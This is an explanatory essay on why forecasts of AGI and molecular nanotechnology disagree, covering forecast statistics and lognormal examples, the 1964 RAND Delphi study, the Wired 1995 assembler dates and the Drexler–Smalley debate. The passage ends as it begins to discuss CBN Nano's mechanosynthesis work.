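# How Forecasts of AGI, Nanotechnology and Other Transformative Technologies Disagree, and How the Disagreement Is Made Explicit

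## What it means for forecasts to differ in size and not in direction

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when a technology will reach a named milestone, given as a year, a range of years, or a probability for each year. Forecasters have tried to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of products by placing molecules or atoms at chosen positions. Neither has past arrivals from which to estimate a typical delay, and the forecasts differ widely. Hastings-Woodhouse reports in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that most experts in the relevant industries think AGI is possible, but that different groups' forecasts range from a couple of years to more than two decades. Individuals can differ even more. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*,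 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AGI. Ana says it will arrive in about 5 years, and Ben says about 40. They disagree about when it will arrive.

The two numbers don't establish that Ana and Ben agree on where things are heading and differ only on the speed, though that may be right. They may be quoting different statistics or dating different events. Ben may even think that present AI research is a dead end and that finding another approach will take 40 years.

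### Direction and magnitude

Two people's forecasts differ in size when they agree that a milestone will be reached but disagree about how long it will take. If they disagree about whether the milestone is possible, or whether present work leads towards it at all, their forecasts differ in direction.

Forecasters who doubt that a technology is possible are fairly easy to spot because they put some probability on "never", but those who doubt that present work will lead to it may still give an ordinary date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat doubt about present work as arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting. They divide the dispute into two questions: whether AI will keep improving as developers add data and computing power, and whether that path is "pointed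 at the right destination". Their main example of a doubter is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models of the present kind cannot reach human-level intelligence. Yet in 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates.

The distance between two forecast dates is a poor guide to whether the forecasters differ in direction. LeCun and someone who expects larger language models to reach AGI in eight years give nearly the same date, but they disagree completely about which research to fund. Ben, on the other hand, may accept everything Ana believes about the route and simply expect each step to take eight times as long.

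### What "in 5 years" can mean

When someone who has thought about the matter says AGI will arrive in 5 years, the number summarises a probability distribution over dates. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists several summaries that a speaker might intend.

The mode is the single most likely arrival year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the technology a 50% chance of having arrived. Other quantiles are defined the same way, so the 10% quantile is the year by which that chance is 10%. The mean is the average of all possible arrival times, weighted by their probabilities.

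The mean fails as a summary of arrival times when a forecast allows that AGI may never arrive. Suppose Ana puts 1% on "never", perhaps because a catastrophe or a permanent ban comes first. To calculate her mean, she has to multiply that 1% by an arrival time, but "never" has none. If she treats it as an infinite wait, the mean is infinite; if she gives it no value, the mean is undefined. She could average only over the futures in which AGI does arrive (a conditional mean), but that would leave out her only doubt about direction. The median works better, since it exists as long as "never" has less than 50%. The LessWrong post's author guesses that most people have the median in mind.

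People do confuse these statistics. The forecasting group AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with median-type figures from its new one. Such a comparison doesn't separate a change in the group's views from the difference between the two statistics.

### Two forecasts worked through

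To see how much this matters, give Ana and Ben full distributions. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, suits the purpose: it allows no negative waits and has a long tail of late dates. Let the medians be 5 and 40 years, and let both have a standard deviation of 1 on the (natural) log scale. If $m$ is the median and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, the probability of arrival by year $t$ is

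$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\big(\ln(t/m)\big).$$

For year 10, Ana's probability is $\Phi(\ln 2) = \Phi(0.69)$, or about 76%, and Ben's is $\Phi(\ln 0.25) = \Phi(-1.39)$, or about 8%. The same formula gives the rest of their beliefs.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 1.4 years | 11 years |
| Mode | 1.8 years | 15 years |
| Median | 5 years | 40 years |
| Mean | 8.2 years | 66 years |
| 90% quantile | 18 years | 144 years |
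| Probability by year 10 | 76% | 8% |

Ana could honestly say "about 2 years", "5 years" or "about 8 years" without changing her mind. Her mean is 4.5 times her mode, so two people with identical beliefs could seem to differ by more than a factor of four if one quoted the mean and the other the mode. Mixing the two can also make a real disagreement look smaller. If Ana quotes her mean and Ben his mode, they seem to differ by less than a factor of two.

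The table also shows why a ratio describes their gap better than a number of years. Ben's figure is 8 times Ana's in every row that gives a time, and the same ratio holds all along the curves. The difference in years grows from about 10 at the 10% quantile to 35 at the median and 126 at the 90% quantile.

The same holds for the overlap between the two forecasts, which is the area that lies under both probability curves. When both forecasters have a log standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the ratio of their medians is $r$, the overlap is

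$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The formula gives Ana and Ben an overlap of about 30%. It uses only the ratio of their medians, so forecasters with medians of 1 and 8 years also overlap by 30%, even though they are only 7 years apart. Forecasters with medians of 100 and 135 years are 35 years apart, as Ana and Ben are, but overlap by 88%.

The overlap also depends on the widths of the forecasts. Halving the log standard deviation, which makes Ana and Ben both much surer, cuts the overlap from 30% to about 4% without moving either median. When two forecasts have different widths, no single ratio describes the gap, and one has to compare them quantile by quantile. Someone with a fixed deadline may not care about the ratio. For a ten-year plan, the useful comparison is between the probabilities the two forecasts give for those ten years, 76% and 8%.

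Suppose a third person has no reason to trust either Ana or Ben more than the other. A simple way to combine their forecasts is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities for each date. The pooled probability of AGI by year 10 is about 42%. The pooled median is about 14 years, well short of the 22.5 years found by averaging the two medians. Neither Ana nor Ben believes anything close to 42%, and the pooled number alone doesn't show that one adviser thinks AGI is likely within the decade and the other thinks it very unlikely.

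Waiting is a slow way to settle the disagreement. Suppose ten years pass without AGI. Ana had given that outcome 24% and Ben had given it 92%, so someone who began by trusting them equally should now favour Ben by nearly 4 to 1. That is far from conclusive, and Ana need not concede. Removing the first ten years from her original curve leaves a median about 6 years after that decade ends. This is the practical reason to look for cruxes, which are narrower questions whose answers would move one or both sides and may come much sooner.

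Carla agrees with Ben about the timing if AGI is possible, but she puts 30% on "never", which makes her median about 70 years. The extra 30 years come from her doubt about direction, meaning whether AGI will ever happen. Someone who saw only the two medians would think she expects slower progress than Ben does. If she raised "never" to 50%, she would have no median to report. Forecasters should therefore be asked separately how likely AGI is ever to happen and when they expect it if it does.

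### Spread within one forecast and between several

Ana alone allows for anything from 1.4 to 18 years in the middle 80% of her distribution. That is a spread within one forecast, and it measures how unsure she is. The distance from Ana to Ben is a spread between forecasts, and it measures how much they disagree. Economists have kept the two apart for decades; Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, traces the practice to a 1987 paper by Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros. For a linear pool the arithmetic is exact:

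variance of the pool = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means.

On the log scale, Ana and Ben each have a variance of 1, and the variance of their two means is 1.08, so disagreement accounts for about 52% of the pool's total variance. In calendar years, the share falls to about 18%, because Ben's very long tail accounts for most of the total. The beliefs are the same in both calculations, so anyone who reports the share of uncertainty that comes from disagreement should state the scale.

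Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence that they know much. Two copies of Ana would agree completely, but each one's 90% quantile would still be 13 times her 10% quantile. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) contains a model in which disagreement shrinks while each forecaster's uncertainty grows, because the information they share goes stale and they all fall back towards the same long-run average. That mechanism needs a quantity with a long-run average, which inflation may have and the arrival date of AGI does not. But AGI forecasters could still agree closely while each remains very uncertain, simply because they read the same few sources.

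### What a date refers to

So far Ana and Ben have been dating the same event. They may not be. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people commonly run together:

- **Capability:** the first system with the ability in question exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** firms and individuals use that ability in widely available products and workflows.
- **Societal change:** the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states.

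Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast societal change. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The usual precedent for the lag between a capability and the societal change that follows is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. If the lag is 35 years, which is within that range, and Ana's 5 years refers to capability while Ben's 40 years refers to societal change, their forecasts are the same despite the eightfold difference.

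Whether AI will follow that precedent is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users two months after launch, as evidence that it may not. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reuters took it from an analyst's note and a user count measures only the shallowest kind of deployment.

Their report needs to be read with some care, since language models drafted most of its text, which the human team directed, checked and revised. In comparing survey answers, they mistakenly define "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. As they correctly state in their summary, the survey whose numbers they quote asked about machines that outperform people at every task, which is a much harder target.

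*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides better evidence that people can expect large advances in AI without expecting large economic effects, because the same respondents answered questions about both. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong accuracy records and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 61% chance, and the AI experts 62%, that the world in 2030 would best fit either a "moderate" or a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. Yet the economists expected American output to grow by about 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official and private projections. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive,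 they raised their forecast to 3.5%.

In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited sources of delay: slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. A variance decomposition in the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is consistent with this. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

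Whether two forecasts differ in direction or only in size therefore depends on the stage being forecast. An economist may agree with Ana about when AGI will exist but doubt that it will transform the economy at all. They would agree on both direction and size for capability, but differ in direction for society. Sarma and colleagues call people of roughly this kind "economic skeptics", and rightly don't place them on the same scale as people who think AGI itself is far away.

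Each method of elicitation, the procedure that turns a belief into a stated number, removes some of these ambiguities and leaves others. In a survey, many specialists answer the same question, but its wording can shift their answers by decades. Forecasting platforms and public bets depend on resolution criteria, written rules for deciding when a prediction has come true. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these rules narrow the target and so lead to earlier dates. Quantitative models split a date into separate beliefs, such as how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. Tournaments score forecasters and may require opponents to argue. In paired debates, named individuals look for the cruxes, the points on which their disagreement depends. Standing panels question the same people repeatedly over time. In scenario elicitation, people describe possible futures, choose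 among them or assign them probabilities instead of naming a year. In a Delphi study, which RAND applied to long-range technological forecasts in 1964, experts answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers, and answer again.

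## The RAND Delphi study of 1964

RAND researchers tried the Delphi method about ten years before they applied it to distant technologies. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions production by a given amount. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at first, but only about 3 times the lowest after five questionnaires. Yet the experts had picked quite different targets, and only the steel industry appeared in every selection.

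Helmer later worked with T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant, on forecasts up to 50 years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) defends the attempt by arguing that governments already rely on intuition to plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, so someone should at least collect experts' intuitions systematically.

### Who answered and what they saw

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, so the group was hardly an independent sample of experts. Nearly half of the respondents were engineers or physical scientists. Those from outside RAND included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the philosopher Carl Hempel.

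The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Members answered in writing and never debated face to face, because Gordon and Helmer did not want the answers to be influenced by oratory, prestige or people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they had stated in public.

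Members of the science panel first listed inventions they thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the lists to 49 items. In the second questionnaire, members divided their probability for each item among several future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each member gave the item a 50% chance. They then reported the median of those years and the two quartiles, the years that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the panel. The panel's median is therefore a median of individual medians, and the gap between the quartiles measures how much members differed, not how uncertain any one member was.

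In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer announced a reasonable consensus on 10 items and invited objections. They sent back 17 of the others with a summary of the panel's current opinion, and asked members who had given unusually early or late dates to explain why. In the fourth, members saw the majority's view and the minority's reasons, then gave their final answers. The results for two items follow, with the quartiles in brackets.

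| Questionnaire | Chemical control of heredity | Personality-changing drugs in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

For heredity, the gap between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 20, while the median hardly moved. The minority had argued that it would happen late or never, because doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was developing out of reach, which would first require a way to gestate it outside the womb. For the drugs, the median moved forward by 67 years.

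Gordon and Helmer reworded both items between questionnaires, and the panel's participants changed too, so the table can't be read as a record of people changing their minds. "Chemical control over heredity" ended up as the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects. Fewer than one in ten of the science panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and nearly half answered only one. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and were even less sure why the medians had moved.

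### When, whether, and what the question meant

Gordon and Helmer drew each forecast as a bar running from the lower quartile to the upper, with a peak at the median. They compressed the time scale after 2020 and put "never" at its far end, which let them include people who doubted that an item would happen at all. "Never" meant that a respondent's probability never reached 50%, so someone who gave an invention a 40% chance of eventually arriving would be recorded the same way as someone who thought it physically impossible.

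Two panels estimated a date for a direct link between a person's brain and a computer that would extend the person's intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never. The automation panel's median was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The medians are only ten years apart, but a quarter of the science panel expected the link by 1990, and another quarter did not think it more likely than not at any date. Those members differed partly on direction, which the panel's median does not show.

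Surgeons have since implanted devices that let paralysed people control a computer by thought. These devices join brain and machine, but they make up for a lost ability and don't extend intelligence, so the forecast has come half true at best. The science panel was more doubtful about education by recording information directly on the brain (median 2600, quartiles 1997 and never). In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) reports that researchers had managed something similar in mice but not in people.

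In the third round, Gordon and Helmer distinguished several kinds of disagreement in their notes to the science panel. They told members that everyone expected control of heredity and disagreed only about the date. They reported that a majority thought control of gravity would probably never happen. They suspected that members had interpreted the question about linking brain and computer differently. One respondent made the same complaint about the whole exercise, writing that people who agreed on all the technology and politics could still end up on "opposite ends of a range of guesses".

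That problem was hard to fix in the item closest to present forecasts of AGI. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel about computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, for which the panel gave a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last questionnaire, they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

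Gordon and Helmer present this as a success for careful wording, and it did produce agreement. But the new wording also changed what the panel was forecasting, because a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth.

No machine met the description in 1990, the panel's final median date. Language models can now read printed questions and diagrams and answer them, although a high score means little if the test was in a model's training data. If the ability dates to the 2020s, it took more than twice as long as the 26 years the median implied. The third round's upper quartile of 2025 roughly allowed for such a wait, but the panel lowered it to 2000 in the final round.

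### Disagreement by a factor

Gordon and Helmer compared the items with median dates up to 2020 and found that disagreement grew with distance. On average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the wait until the median, and the median lay about a third of the way up from the lower quartile. If the median is $x$ years away, the quartiles are then at roughly

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{3}x.$$

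Their own example has a lower quartile of 1988, a median of 2000 and an upper quartile of 2024, which were 24, 36 and 60 years away. The upper quartile is 24 years from the median and the lower one only 12, but the ratios between the waits are nearly equal. The median wait is 1.5 times the lower-quartile wait, and the upper-quartile wait is about 1.7 times the median wait. The two ratios would be equal in a lognormal distribution, the shape used for Ana and Ben.

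The 1964 dates were roughly lognormal, at least around the middle. The upper quartile was about 2.5 times as far in the future as the lower one whether the median wait was 10 years or 40, so the experts' disagreement in years grew in proportion to the wait. This pattern is an average over many items, and it can't describe those where a large share of the panel said "never", since a lognormal distribution gives that answer no probability.

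Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found a much closer lognormal fit when he asked students to guess figures such as the number of telephones in Africa. He concluded that they were thinking about the size of the answer in terms of ratios. This suggests that the pattern in the dates may come more from how people guess unfamiliar quantities than from how technologies develop.

Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which members were 90% confident that an item would have occurred. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they were 50% confident. The members seem to have been overconfident, because their forecasts differed from each other by more than their stated uncertainty would suggest. If the dates were lognormal with the average quartiles above, about one member in five would have given a 50% year later than a typical colleague's 90% year.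 This fraction is rough because the two averages don't cover exactly the same items.

Some of the disagreement was about how much effort and money would go into a weapon, rather than about the engineering. The weapons panel dated each system twice, once assuming that policy stayed as it was and once assuming a crash programme. For more than half the systems, a crash programme cut the expected wait by at least half. When members then had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would happen, the gap between the quartiles typically grew by about 40%.

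### Information or conformity

Across the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the final gap between quartiles was typically five eighths of the original. Gordon and Helmer claimed to have replaced the pressures of a meeting with "the milder form of anonymous social pressure" that comes from seeing the group's answers. If that pressure caused most of the change, the narrower ranges are no reason to trust the dates more.

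A small RAND experiment in the same year gives some reason to be suspicious of consensus in Delphi studies. As Brown describes it, staff members answered 20 questions that the experimenters could check in an almanac. One group saw feedback between rounds, and the other answered again without it. Answers converged in both groups, so some of the convergence came merely from reconsidering them. Feedback produced a sharper consensus, but after two rounds the group that received it was no more accurate than the other.

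Dalkey ran a much larger series in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the results were more favorable to Delphi. After feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. He describes the improvement as real but small.

It isn't obvious why the group's answer should improve. If everyone simply moved towards the median, it would stay where it was, because it shifts only when some people cross it. Dalkey found that people who kept their original answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the less accurate people moved towards the centre, they pulled the group's average towards the answers of those who hadn't moved. This accounts for part of the improvement and doesn't require anyone to learn more about the subject.

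Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer tended to change their answers more. They couldn't see the true answer, so they were presumably drawing on knowledge they had failed to use the first time. But distance from the median had a far stronger effect than distance from the true answer, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question. Feedback then reduced the spread more than it reduced the error. A narrow range at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range at the start.

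Even the first-round spread understated the error. Dalkey's groups were further from the truth than chance variation between members would explain, so their members shared a bias. The 1964 population panel probably did too. Its entire middle range lay below a straightforward extrapolation of past growth, and it expected about 8 billion people by 2100. Bauman points out that the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. More rounds of feedback can't reliably correct an error that nearly everyone on a panel shares.

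If Delphi worked mainly by spreading information, it should work better when people exchange reasons as well as numbers. Dalkey tested this by having students with outlying answers explain them to the group, but the explanations didn't make the group more accurate. I would not rely too heavily on that result for technology forecasts, however.

A student guessing at a statistic has little to explain, but the point about the inaccessible embryo was a specific claim that a biologist on the panel could check. Dalkey thought short-range predictions behaved much like his almanac questions, but he wanted more controlled tests before relying on the similarity.

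Gordon and Helmer answered the charge that their method favours the majority over a lone forecaster who turns out to be right. They replied that Delphi is supposed to reject an outlying view only after its holder has failed to justify it to the others. They admitted that they had not done this properly in 1964, and that they should have pressed the minority harder for their reasons and given the panels a chance to criticise those reasons, with an extra round if necessary.

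They also argued that the usual alternatives share Delphi's faults, often in a worse form. Dalkey's comparison of Delphi with ordinary discussion modestly supports this claim. Two groups of five alternated between the two methods, and the questionnaire median was more accurate than the discussion group's consensus on 13 questions and less accurate on 7. The difference is not statistically significant, but in a further experiment discussion also failed to improve on the answers people had reached through feedback.

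To reduce excessive convergence, Dalkey proposed that respondents no longer see the median. Each would learn only where their own answer ranked in the group, so outliers would have a reason to reconsider but no number to copy. Later forecasting panels have often gone further and kept individual answers separate instead of seeking convergence.

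## Dates and scenarios for molecular nanotechnology, 1995 to the present

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced molecular assemblers to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that it bonds there, and repeat this until every atom of the product is where the design puts it. Drexler calls this process mechanosynthesis, and it differs from ordinary chemistry, in which molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas. His more technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory in which arrays of tiny devices make small parts and larger devices join them. The factory could also build more factories. According to GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, each of the smallest devices would perform over a million operations a second, and the factory would build a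 one-kilogram object in under three hours.

### Five experts and an average

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five experts, including Drexler, to date five milestones in nanotechnology for a feature called "Reality Check". They gave these dates for the molecular assembler:

| Expert | Date | Wait from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 2000 | 5 years |
| Robert Birge, chemist | 2005 | 10 years |
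| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 2010 | 15 years |
| Eric Drexler, engineer | 2015 | 20 years |
| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 2025 | 30 years |

*Wired* printed the plain average, 2011, a year that none of the five forecasters had given. The average doesn't show how widely they disagreed: Brenner expected a wait six times as long as Smalley did. Anyone who believed Smalley had to prepare at once, without the generation that Brenner's forecast allowed.

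The five dates given for the nanocomputer, another of the milestones, ran from 2010 to 2100. With so few answers, one very late date has a large effect on the average. Changing 2100 to 2050 would have made the average ten years earlier.

Still, the assembler dates look like an ordinary disagreement about how far away an assembler was. The median of the five dates was 15 years away, and the second-earliest and second-latest were 10 and 20 years away. For a median of 15 years, the RAND pattern of 1964 gives quartiles of about 10 and 25 years. The dates give no sign that any of the five forecasters doubted that an assembler was possible.

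In November 1997, three years before Smalley's forecast date, Pescovitz reported in the newspaper article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications of nanotechnology were still scarce. All five forecast dates, which ranged from 2000 to 2025, have now passed and nobody has built an assembler, so the full range was wrong as well as the average.

### Smalley's case against the assembler

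Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He said that a device that places atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control the atoms around the reaction site, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit because they are themselves made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

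Drexler answered in an open letter, which opens the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that none of his proposals had such fingers. An assembler, he argued, would position whole reactive molecules and, like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells), would not need to grip each atom.

Smalley agreed that fingers were impossible and took the comparison with enzymes as a literal description of the machine. He wrote that enzymes can do precise chemistry but work in water, so they can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. If Drexler meant to do without water, Smalley wrote, he would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

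Drexler replied that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would carry the molecules, as a solvent does in ordinary chemistry. A molecule drifting in a liquid can react with anything it bumps into, but one that a machine holds in place meets only the site it is pressed against, which prevents most side reactions. The atoms inside the molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine doesn't have to control them separately. Other chemical groups fixed near the site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose something else to build.

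In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm can make two molecules react by pushing them together, but he thought it would usually produce the wrong reaction. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path as bonds break and form, and that an arm controls only a few of the many directions in which they can move. Guiding them properly would take something very like an enzyme, which needs a liquid. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably without such a guide.

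Smalley then claimed that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly agreed the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, but Drexler had left a gap. He listed the many things chemists can make in solution or from vapour, which doesn't show that a mechanical arm can make them too, and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the rest. The length of Smalley's list is a good crux because chemists can test the reactions one by one.

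Other sceptics did not think Smalley had won. In an interview that GiveWell quotes, Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works on moving atoms with microscope probes, said Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. Moriarty accepted that mechanical force alone can drive the chemistry of single atoms, but he doubted that the method would extend from a few carefully chosen materials to nearly all materials.

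The physicist Richard Jones, also quoted there, wrote that the exchange had not delivered the "killer blow" sceptics hoped for. He worried that rigid machines might work only in a vacuum at low temperatures, which would give them almost no economic importance. Someone with that view could accept an early date for the first assembler and still expect it to have little economic effect.

### What Smalley had dated

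Strangely, the man who gave the earliest date later called the assembler impossible. He may have changed his mind between 1995 and 2001, or his date may have been for something other than an assembler.

Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, so he knew what Drexler meant by an assembler. But he used the word "nanotechnology" more broadly. An MIT Technology Review article written after his Nobel Prize describes his conviction that controlling the structure of materials down to a few atoms would have an immense effect on computing and medicine. By 1995 physicists had positioned single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which uses a very fine tip to image a surface and can also push atoms across it. A guess of 5 years was sensible if Smalley took "assembler" to mean a better tool of that kind, but astonishing if he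 meant a machine that could build almost anything, including itself. I think he was probably predicting the simpler tool, though a single year under a two-word heading is weak evidence.

In 2003 Smalley and Drexler were still discussing different machines. Smalley criticized the idea of a self-replicating robot small enough to spread around the world, and told Drexler that he had "scared our children". Drexler defended a factory with no roaming robots. But both machines need mechanosynthesis, and the two men disagreed about whether it could work for more than a handful of reactions. Better definitions would not have resolved that disagreement.

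If *Wired* had repeated its question in 2003 and the other four experts had kept their dates, Smalley's answer would have changed from 2000 to "never", and the median would have moved from 2010 to 2015. No average could have been calculated with his answer included, and an editor who left him out would have printed 2014, three years later than the original average. Readers would not have seen that one of the five experts had gone from expecting an assembler within five years to thinking it impossible.

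Drexler ended his open letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who say it's impossible are "probably wrong". By then Smalley had said that assemblers were possible and later that they were impossible, and he was certainly wrong about the year 2000.

### Estimates after the debate

The debate did little to narrow the range of forecast dates. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. At a National Academies meeting for a review of American nanotechnology research, David Berube put molecular manufacturing at least 50 years away.

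In *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*, a post for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, CP objected that Berube's field was communication and rhetoric. That is true, but it doesn't give anyone else's date more weight, because every estimate was a guess, as CP admitted in the same post.

A debate in Australia shortly before the review came out in 2006 is more revealing, because the scientists were all responding to the same claim. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group concerned with the dangers of molecular manufacturing, was touring the country to warn that desktop factories might be close. Christine collected the replies in *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated*. William Price thought such factories might be possible, but not within 15 years. Chennupati Jagadish said 30 or 40 years, "if at all". Ned Seeman,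 who builds machines out of DNA, called Treder's suggestion wildly optimistic and added that in a hundred years "anything is possible".

Christine recalled that the usual estimate had once been "never" and then "centuries", and joked that it might be shrinking exponentially. On her account, people had gone from disagreeing about whether the technology would arrive to disagreeing about how long it would take. The quotations only partly support her. Jagadish's "if at all" could mean a 5% or a 60% doubt, and Seeman was declining to rule something out rather than predicting it.

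The National Academies' review gave no date. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing might reach. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had been harsher in 2004, writing that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating nano-robot to be impossible and citing Smalley's two objections. GiveWell points out that it is unclear how far this view applies to a factory.

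Nick Beckstead, a former colleague of Drexler's at Oxford, wrote GiveWell's review for the foundation Open Philanthropy and interviewed five people who knew the subject. According to its summary, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded Treder's organisation, had the shortest timelines, at about ten years. The other three expected a longer wait. Adam Marblestone thought it extremely unlikely that the technology would pose serious risks within ten years. Moriarty guessed that, optimistically, researchers might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but too slowly for manufacturing.

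The gap looks much smaller in the notes to the interviews. Drexler said it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of the start of a well-funded, well-organised research programme, but he expected it to take a long time without one. Phoenix also counted his ten years from the start of a secret government project. Marblestone thought such a project unlikely, so he could have accepted both men's figures without changing his own. Part of the disagreement, as on RAND's weapons panel, was about how much effort would go into development.

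In 2022 Ben Snodin, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, separated feasibility from timing more carefully. He gave a 20–70% chance that "advanced nanotechnology", a somewhat wider category than Drexler's factory, is feasible in principle. If it is, his median date for its development was about 2110. If the chance of feasibility is below 50%, there is no overall median date, because the overall probability of development never reaches 50%. Even at 70%, the overall median comes well after 2110, when the conditional probability reaches about 71%.

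Snodin also guessed that the field had covered perhaps 10% of the distance in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so his median assumes that progress will speed up a great deal. Artificial intelligence is one reason he gives. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4–5%, and about 3 points of that came from futures in which transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives first:

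$$0.16 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \approx 0.03.$$

Snodin's estimate multiplies three probabilities: that transformative AI arrives by 2040, that the nanotechnology is feasible, and that it then follows by 2040. Snodin called all these numbers unstable and invited readers to substitute their own. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 and keeps the other two factors gets 10%. Two people who agree on all the chemistry and engineering can differ by a factor of three on nanotechnology because they disagree about AI.

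### Carbon atoms placed by machine

Laboratory evidence on Smalley's list of reactions has been available since 2025. It comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. The company worked for years with little publicity. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the company's researchers, says that patent applications had replaced journal submissions. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed had thought that a close observer of the field was unlikely to be surprised, but an observer would have had to read patents to follow this work.

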